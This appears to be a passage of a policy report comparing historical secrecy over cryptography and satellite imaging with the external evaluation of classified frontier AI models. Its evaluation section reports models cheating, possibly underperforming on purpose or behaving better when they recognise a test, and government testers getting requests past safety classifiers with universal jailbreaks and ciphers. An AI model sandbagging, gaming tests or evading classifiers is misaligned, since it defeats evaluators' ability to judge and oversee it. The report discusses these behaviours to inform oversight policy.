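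If the NSA adopts them, the effect will be close to what the claim predicts, but for one ability rather than whole models. People with clearances could use the strongest models to study codes, while the public versions would refuse such requests. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the agency's role to "a secret regulatory regime". If so, the government has gone well beyond the June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI. As in June, the pressure comes from national security officials, and nothing in these accounts suggests the companies were trying to escape lawsuits or state reporting duties.

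The handling of the discovery resembles IBM's silence about differential cryptanalysis. In both cases a company found an attack and agreed with the NSA to keep the details quiet. But IBM's customers did not learn that the attack existed until Biham and Shamir published it, whereas in 2026 the public learned within months that something was wrong and what to use instead. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. The proposed clearance rule would be stricter than anything the NSA obtained in 1981, when authors decided whether to send in their papers. It would restrict who could do the research and exclude most foreign researchers.

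Cryptographers generally accept a delay before publishing a dangerous attack. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of the field, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research itself. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that people trust codes because they have survived public attack, and that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories. She also has a commercial interest, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The record since 1970 supports her claim that discoveries spread, but also shows that even a three-year lead is long enough to replace many vulnerable systems if people know which ones to replace.

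Soghoian worries most about the silence around the discovery. As he understands it, the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy, and he fears that everyone else will rush into costly upgrades that take important systems down. Twenty-one cryptographers, most of them academics, have formed an independent panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), to advise on how to disclose a break and communicate with the people it affects. The group could take the role that the NSA had in the 1980s, with members who do not also work as codebreakers. But it can advise only on findings that the companies and the government choose to show it.

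### The five questions

1. Who had the capability first? GCHQ had public-key encryption, and IBM and the NSA had differential cryptanalysis, so neither moved from public to secret use. Davida, Nicolai and Merkle made their own inventions. The AI companies found the 2026 weaknesses themselves, whether or not the NSA had found them before.
2. What made it secret? GCHQ's staff were bound by their employment, IBM went along with the NSA's wishes, and Davida and Nicolai received legal orders. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods after consulting the government. A reform of secrecy orders would have changed only the Davida and Nicolai cases.
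3. How long did the secret lead last? It usually lasted between three and seven years, with differential cryptanalysis as the long exception. A mathematician can repeat a discovery with little more than paper, whereas training a frontier model takes a data centre, so secrecy about a model might hold for longer. On the other hand, a rival that caught up could look for the same weaknesses, now knowing that they exist.
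4. Who outside could check it while it was secret? Hardly anyone could examine the secret work, apart from allied agencies and a few chosen experts such as the Skipjack panel. Outsiders did much better with Dual_EC_DRBG, where the method was public and only its designers' intentions were secret. In December 2026 British officials confirmed that the new discovery was real, and Cloudflare received a briefing, but independent cryptographers could not test the findings.
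5. Was legal cost on public use the cause? Export law did make strong encryption expensive to sell, for most of a decade. Companies responded by weakening their products, moving work abroad, lobbying or, in Lotus's case, giving the NSA part of each key. Researchers published anyway or went to court. No well-known developer gave up the public market to work only for the government, even though the NSA was a willing sponsor. Encryption was cheap to develop and easy to write abroad, however, and a frontier developer with billions of dollars of computing equipment in the United States would find it much harder to leave.

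## Satellite imaging from secret programme to licensed industry

In the 1960s the US government kept its detailed satellite photographs secret. It now buys many such pictures from companies that also sell to newspapers, insurers and foreign governments. The capability therefore moved from secret to commercial use, the opposite of the shift predicted for AI. But the government kept several ways to restrict access to images, and it used the least formal of them in 2026, during the war with Iran.

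### CORONA and its successors

CORONA was the first US programme to photograph the ground from orbit. It ran from August 1960 to May 1972, according to *Corona Facts* from the NRO, the agency that runs America's spy satellites. The Air Force told the public that the launches were part of a scientific project called Discoverer. Each satellite dropped its exposed film in a capsule, and an aeroplane caught the capsule by its parachute.

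The resolution of an image is the ground size of one pixel, so a smaller number means a sharper picture. At 1 metre, a car covers about nine pixels and is a smudge. At 0.3 metres it covers about 100, enough to tell a car from a pickup truck. CORONA used film, which has no pixels, so its figures are the size of the smallest detail an analyst could make out. SpaceFromSpace, an unofficial archive of declassified pictures, lists the best resolution of the early secret systems. The table compares them with satellites whose images anyone could buy.

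| Satellite | In use or launched | Who could get the images | Finest resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORONA | 1960–72 | US government | 12 m at first, later 1.8 m |
| GAMBIT-1 | 1963–67 | US government | 0.6 m |
| HEXAGON | 1971–86 | US government | 0.6 m |
| Landsat 1 (US) | 1972 | Public | 80 m |
| SPOT 1 (France) | 1986 | Public | 10 m |
| IKONOS (US) | 1999 | Public | 1 m |
| QuickBird (US) | 2001 | Public | 0.6 m |
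| WorldView-3 (US) | 2014 | Public | 0.3 m |

Secret satellites reached a resolution of 0.6 metres by 1967 at the latest, and the public had no access to images that sharp until QuickBird, at least 34 years later. No known secret lead in cryptography lasted half as long. Repeating CORONA required rockets, which repeating a mathematical discovery does not, and the programme's first 12 attempts to bring back a capsule failed.

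During those years the public had to take the government's word for what the pictures showed. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 warning that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, with CORONA's pictures available, the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers. Officials began to say publicly that America was ahead, but they kept the pictures secret. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold* recounts that Vice President Al Gore announced the release of some 800,000 CORONA images in February 1995, when the newest was almost 23 years old.

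### The Acts of 1984 and 1992

Images from Landsat, the civilian programme, were too coarse to show a house. Congress hoped a company could run the programme at a profit, and the Land Remote-Sensing Commercialization Act of 1984 handed the sale of its images to a private operator. The Act also let the Commerce Department license privately owned satellites, but it required every operator to offer its images to all customers on the same terms. An oil company therefore could not buy exclusive images of a valley it wanted to explore, which removed one of the better reasons to invest in a satellite.

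No company launched a satellite under the Act, though weak demand for low-resolution images probably mattered at least as much as the Act did. The Act resembles the legal costs that AI developers face more than any other rule in this history does, because it made the public market less profitable without forbidding anything.

Foreign sellers moved faster. France began selling images with 10-metre resolution in 1986, and the Soviet Union offered 5-metre images in 1987. By 1992 Russia was selling images of about 2 metres from its own spy satellites. The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 repealed the earlier law, returned Landsat to the government and let private operators choose their customers.

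Lockheed, which had helped to build CORONA, then asked to sell 1-metre images. The Cold War had ended, defence orders were falling, and its engineers knew how to build a satellite that could take them. On 10 March 1994 President Bill Clinton signed a directive, PDD-23, saying that officials would look favourably on a proposed system if the world market already offered something similar or soon would. Lockheed got its licence within weeks. Space Imaging, which Lockheed part-owned, lost its first satellite in a failed launch in April 1999. That September it put IKONOS into orbit, the first commercial satellite to offer 1-metre images.

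### What a licence allowed the government to do

A licence from NOAA, an agency of the Commerce Department, let a company operate a satellite and limited what it could sell, most simply by capping image resolution. GeoEye-1, launched in 2008, could take pictures at 0.41 metres, but the company had to blur them to 0.5 metres for everyone except the US government and customers the government approved. The same satellite thus served both the public market and a closed government channel. NOAA relaxed the limit to 0.4 metres in June 2014 and to 0.25 metres in February 2015, which was finer than any commercial satellite could then achieve.

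A licence could also impose a delay. When NOAA first permitted half-metre images in 2000, it made companies wait 24 hours before handing over the sharpest ones. The wait made the images less useful for tracking military forces, since a tank column can move a long way in a day, but did little harm to mapmakers.

The 1994 directive added a stronger power, known as shutter control. The Commerce Department could order a company to stop taking or selling pictures of an area if the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State decided that national security or foreign policy required it. *Blind Spots* (2026), from the journalism magazine CJR, reports that the government has never formally invoked this power. CJR considers such an order largely protected from a First Amendment challenge because it would go to a satellite company rather than a newspaper, though no court has had one to review.

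In 1996 Congress set a special rule for Israel. The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment barred NOAA from licensing images of the country sharper than those available from commercial sources elsewhere. NOAA set the limit at 2 metres and kept it there for more than 20 years, although a French satellite was selling half-metre images by 2012. Two archaeologists at Oxford, Andrea Zerbini and Michael Fradley, documented the mismatch and campaigned for a change, because the limit also covered the Palestinian territories and made looted or bulldozed sites there hard to see. NOAA changed the limit to 0.4 metres in 2020, about eight years after the French images went on sale.

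### Buying every image of Afghanistan

When the United States began bombing Afghanistan in October 2001, the Pentagon's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to all of IKONOS's pictures of the country instead of using shutter control. It paid about $1.9 million for the first month and renewed the deal for a second. Newspapers and aid groups could not buy sharp new images of the war until the deal lapsed in December.

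The purchase avoided a court case and a quarrel with the company, which welcomed the money. It was cheap because IKONOS was the only commercial satellite that could take such pictures. A year later QuickBird was selling sharper pictures, so the Pentagon would have had to pay two companies. An agency that wanted to take frontier AI off the market this way would have to buy out Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, at prices that reflect tens of billions of dollars in sales.

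The government became the industry's largest customer, but exclusive deals remained rare. In 2010 it awarded two American companies contracts worth up to $7.3 billion over ten years, and both kept selling to the public. When the government later cut the spending, one company bought the other. Their dependence on one buyer became important in 2026.

### The tiers of 2020

NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) rewrote the licence rules around the question of what a customer could get elsewhere. A draft in 2019 had sorted satellites into "low risk" and "high risk". The final rule dropped those categories for three tiers:

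- Tier 1 covers satellites whose images are substantially the same as those available from sellers that NOAA does not license, which in practice means foreign ones. Few restrictions apply, since, as The Space Review explains, there was little to gain by restricting them.
- Tier 2 covers satellites matched only by other American companies. The government can order these to limit their operations in an emergency.
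- Tier 3 covers satellites that nobody else can match. NOAA may add temporary conditions, which normally expire within three years.

The Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Releases New Regulations to Support U.S. Leadership* adds that the rule ended most limits on resolution and barred the government from adding conditions after issuing a licence. The first set of Tier 3 conditions expired on 19 July 2023. NOAA removed 39 of them, according to Breaking Defense, and reduced the area under certain imaging restrictions to less than 1 per cent of the Earth's surface.

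The rule addresses two faults of earlier controls. First, a company knows in advance that a foreign competitor or a set date will free it from a restriction. The Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 included neither condition. Second, officials have to act to keep a Tier 3 limit, whereas they could keep the limit under the Israel rule by doing nothing. A similar rule for AI would probably have released Fable 5 at once if, as Anthropic maintained, other public models could find the same software flaws. It would be harder to apply than the satellite rule, because anyone can compare two satellites by pixel size, while two models may be equally good at writing code but differ widely in their ability to break into networks.

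### Radar as the test of legal pressure

An ordinary camera satellite sees nothing at night or through cloud. A radar satellite sends out microwaves and records the echoes, so it works in both. It combines the echoes from a stretch of its path to imitate an antenna far longer than any rocket could carry. How finely it can separate two objects at different distances depends on its bandwidth, the range of frequencies in each pulse:

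resolution = speed of light ÷ (2 × bandwidth)

A radar bandwidth of 150 megahertz gives a resolution of 1 metre, and 1,200 megahertz gives 12.5 centimetres. Resolution on the ground is somewhat coarser because the radar looks down at an angle.

The United States launched its first Lacrosse radar spy satellite in December 1988. Its resolution is still secret, but outsiders have usually estimated it at about 1 metre. In 1998, NOAA licensed an American company, RDL, to build a commercial 1-metre radar satellite, but barred it from selling ordinary customers images finer than 5 metres. RDL never launched the satellite. In 2009, the US government agreed to allow sales of 1-metre radar images, two years after Germany and Italy launched satellites with that resolution.

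| Launched | Commercial radar satellite | Country | Finest resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | RADARSAT-1 | Canada | 8 m |
| 2007 | TerraSAR-X and COSMO-SkyMed | Germany and Italy | 1 m |
| 2007 | RADARSAT-2 | Canada | 3 m |
| 2018 | ICEYE-X1 | Finland | 10 m |
| 2020 | Capella's Sequoia | United States | 0.5 m |
| 2024 | Foresight-1 | United Arab Emirates | 0.25 m |

American pressure also drove foreign business away from American suppliers. Canada had planned to build RADARSAT-2 on an American spacecraft. But US officials disliked Canada selling 3-metre radar images, NASA would not launch the satellite although it had launched the first RADARSAT, and export approvals were slow. Canada gave the spacecraft contract to an Italian firm instead.

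So the limits had both effects. For some 30 years after the first Lacrosse launch, the government was the only American source of sharp radar images, roughly as the claim predicts. But over the same period it lost the world market to Canadian and then European suppliers, who sold the public steadily sharper radar images.

It is hard to say how much of this the law caused. Radar satellites were expensive and had few private customers. The Canadian, German and Italian governments paid much of the cost of theirs, while American companies had to look for private money. Capella could start in 2016, before the rules changed, because satellites had become small and cheap. On the other hand, investors had little reason to back a company that could not sell its best product, and American firms caught up quickly once they could sell theirs.

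A similar but smaller conflict followed over radar. Breaking Defense reports that the Tier 3 conditions of 2020 capped the resolution of radar images because the Defense Department insisted on it, and that changes in July 2023 removed all the temporary conditions on the main type of commercial radar. Less than three weeks later, the American company Umbra published an image with 16-centimetre resolution. Umbra had been able to make such images for more than two years, according to Viventine, an unsigned web guide to space licences. The UAE now has five Foresight satellites, which it built with Finland's Iceye. Kelevitch (2026) points out in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* that nobody in Washington can switch them off.

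### What outsiders could check with commercial images

Once anyone could buy sharp satellite images, people outside government could check what governments told them. In December 2002 the Institute for Science and International Security, a small Washington research group, published commercial images of Natanz and Arak, two sites in Iran, and explained why they looked like nuclear plants. International inspectors visited Natanz two months later. In April 2022 Russia said that Ukrainians had staged the bodies in the streets of Bucha after Russian troops left. *The New York Times* then found the same bodies in satellite images taken weeks earlier, when the troops were still there.

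Satellite images can't show what people do inside a building, which is why inspectors had to go to Natanz. Good images also cost money and take skill to read. Emily Tripp, who runs the conflict monitor Airwars, told CJR that expensive commercial imagery is becoming a "prerequisite" for investigators who want to be believed.

### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. That day a missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed about 175 people. The Pentagon at first disputed responsibility. Journalists used images from Planet Labs, a California company that photographs most of the world's land every day, to show that the strike was probably American. News organisations later reported that a US military investigation had reached the same conclusion, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026).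 Other images showed more damage to American bases than officials had acknowledged.

Planet then cut off the supply in stages:

1. On 6 March it began holding back new images of the Gulf for four days.
2. On 11 March it lengthened the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran.
3. On 4 April it stopped releasing images of the region indefinitely, going back to 9 March. It said that the government had asked all satellite companies to do so, as reported by Shakil (2026), in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*. Planet would make exceptions case by case.

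Vantor, the company that now owns WorldView-3, told Reuters that the government had not contacted it, though it was applying restrictions of its own.

In TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*, Planet describes its decision as voluntary. A formal order would have had to meet the standard that CJR quotes from the 2020 changes, the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". A request does not have to meet any standard, and it gives a newspaper no order to challenge in court. Two months later, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 in response to a similar request.

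Officials feared that Iran would use the images to target American troops. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used any American company's images, and Iran had other sources, including Chinese ones. Sam Lair, who studies weapons proliferation at the James Martin Center, said that a two-week delay was enough to prevent targeting and guessed that embarrassment explained the indefinite hold. His argument about the delay is persuasive for ships and aircraft, which move, but weaker for radar stations and fuel depots, which stay in place.

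Journalists found substitutes. *The Washington Post* gathered 128 pictures of Iran's strikes from Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against free images from Europe's Copernicus satellites. Kelevitch reports that the newspaper found damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites. But Copernicus images have a resolution of about 10 metres at best. Columbro (2026), in *Se si spengono i satelliti*, notes that people become blurred pixels at that resolution, so nobody could count a crowd at an aid point in Gaza.

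In May, Washington also asked the EU to delay its satellite images, and on 13 July the EU agreed to hold back Copernicus images of the Gulf for 24 hours, according to Voice of Vienna's *EU* (2026). The foreign competition that had defeated American limits on radar was therefore a less dependable check on such limits when the competitor was an ally.

In early July Planet restored access to images of nearly 800 places in Iran, and the BBC and the defence analysts Janes used them to assess damage around Isfahan and Bushehr (InternetUA, *Супутник показав ступінь пошкодження військових і ядерних об’єктів Ірану - ЗМІ*, 2026). The image seller Apollo Mapping told customers in October that the closed zones had shrunk significantly (*Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*). But *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) describes restrictions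 still in place in November over wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where US forces are not officially stationed. The House Intelligence Committee has asked for a plan to regulate satellite companies that hold government contracts.

Nobody had to threaten Planet publicly. CJR reports that defence and intelligence work is the fastest-growing part of its business and grew by more than 50 per cent last year. Ollie Ballinger, a researcher whom Columbro quotes, says the companies respond to pressure because Washington is their main customer. Frontier AI developers still earn most of their money elsewhere, so they can refuse more easily. Each large defence contract makes refusing a little harder, even if it doesn't change the public product.

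### Launches, orbits and copies

A satellite is harder for a government to hide than a model. A launch is loud and visible for miles, and amateurs with binoculars have tracked the orbits of secret satellites for decades. In August 2019 President Trump posted a very sharp photograph of a failed Iranian rocket launch. Within days amateurs had used the shadows and viewing angle to identify the spy satellite that took it, and analysts estimated its resolution at about 10 centimetres. A classified model has no orbit to track, and it can run in a building full of computers that look like any others.

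Model weights are also easier to copy than satellites. A company that wants a second satellite has to build and launch it, which gives officials years of notice and the chance to refuse a licence. Someone who has a model's weights can copy them in minutes, so shutter control could not work on published weights. But if a developer keeps the weights on its own servers, officials can cut off its customers more completely than in satellite imaging, where old pictures remain on journalists' hard drives.

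### The five questions

1. Who had the capability first? The US government did, with private contractors building the equipment. The same contractors later helped carry it into the public market. Frontier AI started with private companies, so the history of CORONA says more about how a secret AI programme might end than about how one would begin.
2. What made it secret? Classification did for the spy satellites. For commercial images, the government used licence terms, a purchase and a request. Repealing shutter control would not have prevented the blackout of 2026.
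3. How long did the secret lead last? It was at least 34 years at 0.6 metres. Foreign sales and contractors in need of work ended it, more than any decision that the secrets had become harmless. A restriction on commercial images lasted two months in 2001, and parts of the one that began in March 2026 were still in force nine months later.
4. Who outside could check? In CORONA's day, almost nobody could outside the government and its contractors. From 1999 newspapers and research groups could check many claims, as long as the companies kept selling. In 2026 they had to rely on European and Iranian pictures, and on American ones that arrived months late.
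5. Was legal cost on public use the cause? It was not for CORONA, which was secret from the start. The 1984 Act and the radar limits did discourage American companies from serving the public, and this supports the first two links of the claim. The third link fails. American contractors were building secret radar satellites ten years before RDL got its licence, so the limits did not push them into that work. The companies that might have sold radar images to the public mostly built nothing, and their customers bought from foreigners.

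## What outside evaluators can check once a model is classified

Outside evaluators can't get a classified model from a second source, so they have to ask the developer for access while the model is inside the company, and an agency once it runs on a classified network. Journalists who lost access to Planet's satellite images of Iran, by contrast, could turn to European and Iranian ones.

### What an external evaluation needs

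A tester needs access to the model itself, with enough time and computing power to try hard tasks many times. The tester also needs a version without safeguards, because if a model refuses to write a cyberattack, the test doesn't show whether it could have written one. Someone who later finds a jailbreak may then get an ability that the test missed.

A model's answers alone can mislead testers, since it may recognise a test and behave better than usual, or do badly on purpose. Testers therefore also need records of how the developer trained and monitored the model. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025 and had an AI system read the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025*, this helped show that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI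 also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

Testers need to question staff too, because documents leave gaps. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, it read the redacted and unredacted drafts, then asked for more evidence, which Anthropic provided in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result.

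Finally, testers need the freedom to publish findings the developer dislikes and the skill to make good use of their access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) quotes Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, who wants expert evaluators and tests that others can repeat.

### One model on three routes

Suppose a developer finishes a frontier model that is very good at finding software flaws. For the first weeks, only the developer's staff use it, and it could still be sold publicly, kept inside the company or moved to a classified network. The table shows what three kinds of evaluator could see. One is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models with their developers' consent.

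| State of the model | Independent testers | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished, not yet released or delivered | Whatever the developer chooses to show | The model, if the developer submits it | Whatever the developer chooses to show |
| On public sale | The public version; more by invitation | The public version, and often one with fewer safeguards | The public version; more by invitation |
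| Internal-only | Whatever the developer chooses to show | The model, if the developer submits it | Whatever the developer chooses to show |
| Unmodified copy on a classified network | The commercial version, if it is still on sale | The commercial version; the agency's copy if the agency agrees | The commercial version; the agency's copy if Washington shares it |
| Version modified for an agency | Nothing | Only what the agency agrees to show | Only what Washington shares |

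Outsiders can check a lot on the first route, and the British institute can do so even before release. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, report that the institute found Anthropic's Mythos, which was not on public sale, could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability. The same attack would take a person about 20 hours. Charnock and colleagues add that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American institutes non-public versions of their classifiers. The government testers found universal jailbreaks and ways to get requests past the classifiers by writing them in cipher, and the companies used these results to strengthen their safeguards.

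Outside evaluators' access to an internal-only model depends entirely on the developer's goodwill, but that is not enough once a model is classified. An agency's requests to a model are usually secret, so the company could not share the monitoring records with a tester who lacks clearance. British officials with clearances would also need the US government to release the information to them, and it can mark a secret as closed to all foreigners. Even access to the commercial version is not guaranteed. As written, the export control of June 2026 would have barred the institute's British staff from Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

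If outside evaluators test a model before it enters classified use, their results still apply to an unmodified copy. The results become less informative once someone retrains the model, removes safeguards or connects it to new tools, and an agency can do all three without telling the evaluators.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has had more access to Anthropic than almost any other outsider. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had on 15 July. One of them, Model 2, was available only to staff and was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing their own aims.

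In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's first response in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

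Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mostly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on the safeguards and the training meant to make the models behave well. A more capable model would therefore weaken the main reason for thinking the risk is low. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that such methods would detect a higher risk.

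The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. After reading them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the public version would have reached the same overall conclusion but trusted the monitoring too much.

Jurkovic and colleagues took on their review before Anthropic gave METR much wider access. Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, five days before the review came out. Six people received company laptops, desks and internal tools, and Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. InternetUA reports that Anthropic gave up any veto over what the team published but kept the right to redact narrow categories, such as customer data and details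 of model architecture. METR may comment publicly on the redactions.

The first big result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November. It estimates how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which outsiders otherwise know about mainly from the company's claims. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, a broader power than the October announcement described. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed details were confidential and could help its competitors move faster.

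*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one disclosed comparison between the public and private texts. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate of just under two and added that exceeding two overall seemed "plausible". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

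The difference mattered under Anthropic's own rules. In a companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But they found it plausible that the models had already crossed the level at which the company's policy calls for an early warning.

In both cases the private evidence was less reassuring than the public version, though it did not overturn Anthropic's conclusion that risk was low. Two sections of one company's report are a small sample, but they suggest that an outsider who reads only what a developer publishes can reach the right broad conclusion and still be too confident in it.

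In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) doubts that METR can restrain Anthropic at all. Gyges points to METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR is too small and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR's findings are some evidence of independent judgment. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version. But this kind of persuasion works because Anthropic wants outsiders to believe its reports, whereas an intelligence agency with a secret model has no customers or investors to reassure.

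### CAISI's agreements

Government testers can examine more classified work than outside evaluators can. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, assess them afterwards and do joint research. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to follow the Commerce Secretary's directives. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models.

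Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, which are among the hardest things for independent testers to obtain. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part and send feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies. The agreements also support "testing in classified environments", so officials can take a commercial model into a secure facility and ask it classified questions.

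Testing a company's model in a classified room is different from testing an agency's classified model. CAISI's agreements are with developers, and the announcement does not entitle it to inspect a version that the Pentagon or an intelligence agency has modified, so CAISI would need that agency's permission.

The agreements are voluntary for developers too. Ball and Frazier doubt that any existing law lets the president force a company to submit a model for testing. The closest is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government obtain supplies for national defence, but they think it fits poorly. They expect companies to cooperate anyway, since none would want the public to learn that it had skipped federal testing just before a wave of cyberattacks.

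NIST gave the number of evaluations but did not list the models or the results. In late 2024, by contrast, CAISI's predecessor and the British institute published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that described the tasks and the scores. In 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that within days of Executive Order 14409, which made the cyber threshold secret, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports. If that is right, the public lost access to reports on government tests even of public models, before any of those models had moved to a classified network.

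### Why some tests have to be secret

To find out whether a model can help someone design a nuclear weapon, a tester has to recognise a correct answer. Few people outside the weapons laboratories can do this, and the law forbids those who can from explaining the answer. The questions may also be dangerous, because a reader can learn from a well-chosen question which problem a bomb designer has to solve. Tests for cyberattacks carry the same risk. An intelligence agency knows which flaws foreign hackers are using, and publishing a test built on those flaws would reveal them to everyone else.

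Secret tests can still make public products safer. The US nuclear weapons agency, NNSA, worked with Anthropic on a classifier that separates worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones, such as a student's homework on reactors. Officials did not have to publish what they knew about bombs. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier was about 96 per cent accurate in early tests and was already running on conversations with Claude.

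Early access also gives defenders time. Ball and Frazier say developers know what a model can do weeks or months before hospitals, small firms and local governments can prepare. They propose testing models for two or three weeks before release, after which CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, could pay for help to the most exposed organisations. Their plan relies on secrecy only briefly, and they want CAISI to base its conclusions on publicly disclosed tests. De Mooy, a critic of the secret framework, also accepts that the government should be able to review powerful models before release and keep some technical details classified.

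### What a secret test cannot settle

When a test result is published, other people can repeat the test and look for mistakes. If the result is secret, they have to take the tester's word for how much effort went into the test, which can vary widely without showing in a short statement of the result.

Suppose testers run a model n times and never see it do something dangerous. If the runs are independent and resemble real use, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below roughly

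3 ÷ n

Two groups of testers could both truthfully report finding no dangerous responses, one after 200 runs and the other after 20,000. The model might still give dangerous responses up to 1.5 per cent of the time in the first case and up to 0.015 per cent in the second. An agency that sent it a million requests a day could therefore face up to 15,000 dangerous responses a day in the first case and up to 150 in the second.

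Even a large number of tests doesn't help if the model behaves differently when it notices it is being tested, or if the testers chose the wrong tasks. Critics find such faults by reading the test method, as cryptographers found the weakness in the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG by reading its design.

Criticism is especially useful in a young field. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra doubts that safety standards can develop if people have to rely on experts' opaque judgment. Her objection applies to the redactions in METR's work as well as to classified testing, though METR can publish a table of the important evidence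 it was and was not able to discuss, so readers can see what is missing.

Secrecy also lets interested parties choose which results to release. In June 2026, Anthropic itself reported CAISI's high opinion of Fable 5's safeguards. Its account may well have been accurate, but the company had reason to publicise a favourable finding but not a bad one.

### Cleared independent evaluators

The most direct solution is to give outside experts security clearances and let them examine the classified version of the model. This has worked for nuclear weapons. JASON is a group of mostly academic scientists, many of whom have clearances, that advises the US government. In 2006 it reviewed the weapons laboratories' secret research on whether the plutonium cores of nuclear warheads were wearing out. JASON concluded in an unclassified summary that most types would last at least 100 years, much longer than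 earlier estimates. People without clearances could use that conclusion in arguing about whether the country needed new warheads.

JASON also shows that such an arrangement is fragile. In 2019 the Pentagon ended the contract through which agencies hired the group, and the NNSA had to step in to keep the group going. An agency that controls the contract, the clearances and the need-to-know decisions can drop a troublesome evaluator without giving a public reason. Gyges's complaint about METR would apply more strongly here, since METR can at least go to the press when Anthropic shuts it out.

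Funding the evaluator is another difficulty. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while admitting that pooled or government money would be better. But if a model is classified, government money would make the government both the funder of the evaluation and the user of the model. Funding from Congress, or through a body that buys no AI, would be safer than a contract with the agency that runs the model.

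Clearances would also exclude many qualified people, since they are generally limited to US citizens. For the rest of their lives, those who got one would probably have to submit their writing to the government before publishing it, which is a lot to ask of researchers whose careers depend on publishing. A small standing panel with fixed terms and a guaranteed right to publish its conclusion and a list of what officials removed would meet most of these objections. Other researchers still could not replicate its work, because only the panel would see the method.

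### Unclassified summaries

De Mooy wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, even if the test questions stay secret. She compares this with the old export rules on encryption, which published the permitted key length, so every company could tell whether its product was covered without the NSA having to reveal how it broke codes. She also asks for yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. When a review leads to a restriction, she wants prompt notice. If officials failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress.

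These figures would show whether the government was using its powers often or slowly, but hardly anything about the quality of the tests. At little risk, a summary could also give the number of runs, how long the testers had, whether they had a version without safeguards, and any evidence that the model detected that it was being tested. None of that would help someone build a weapon. Officials would have better grounds for withholding the model's scores on particular attacks, since an enemy could learn from them which defences to worry about.

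### Disclosure of internal use

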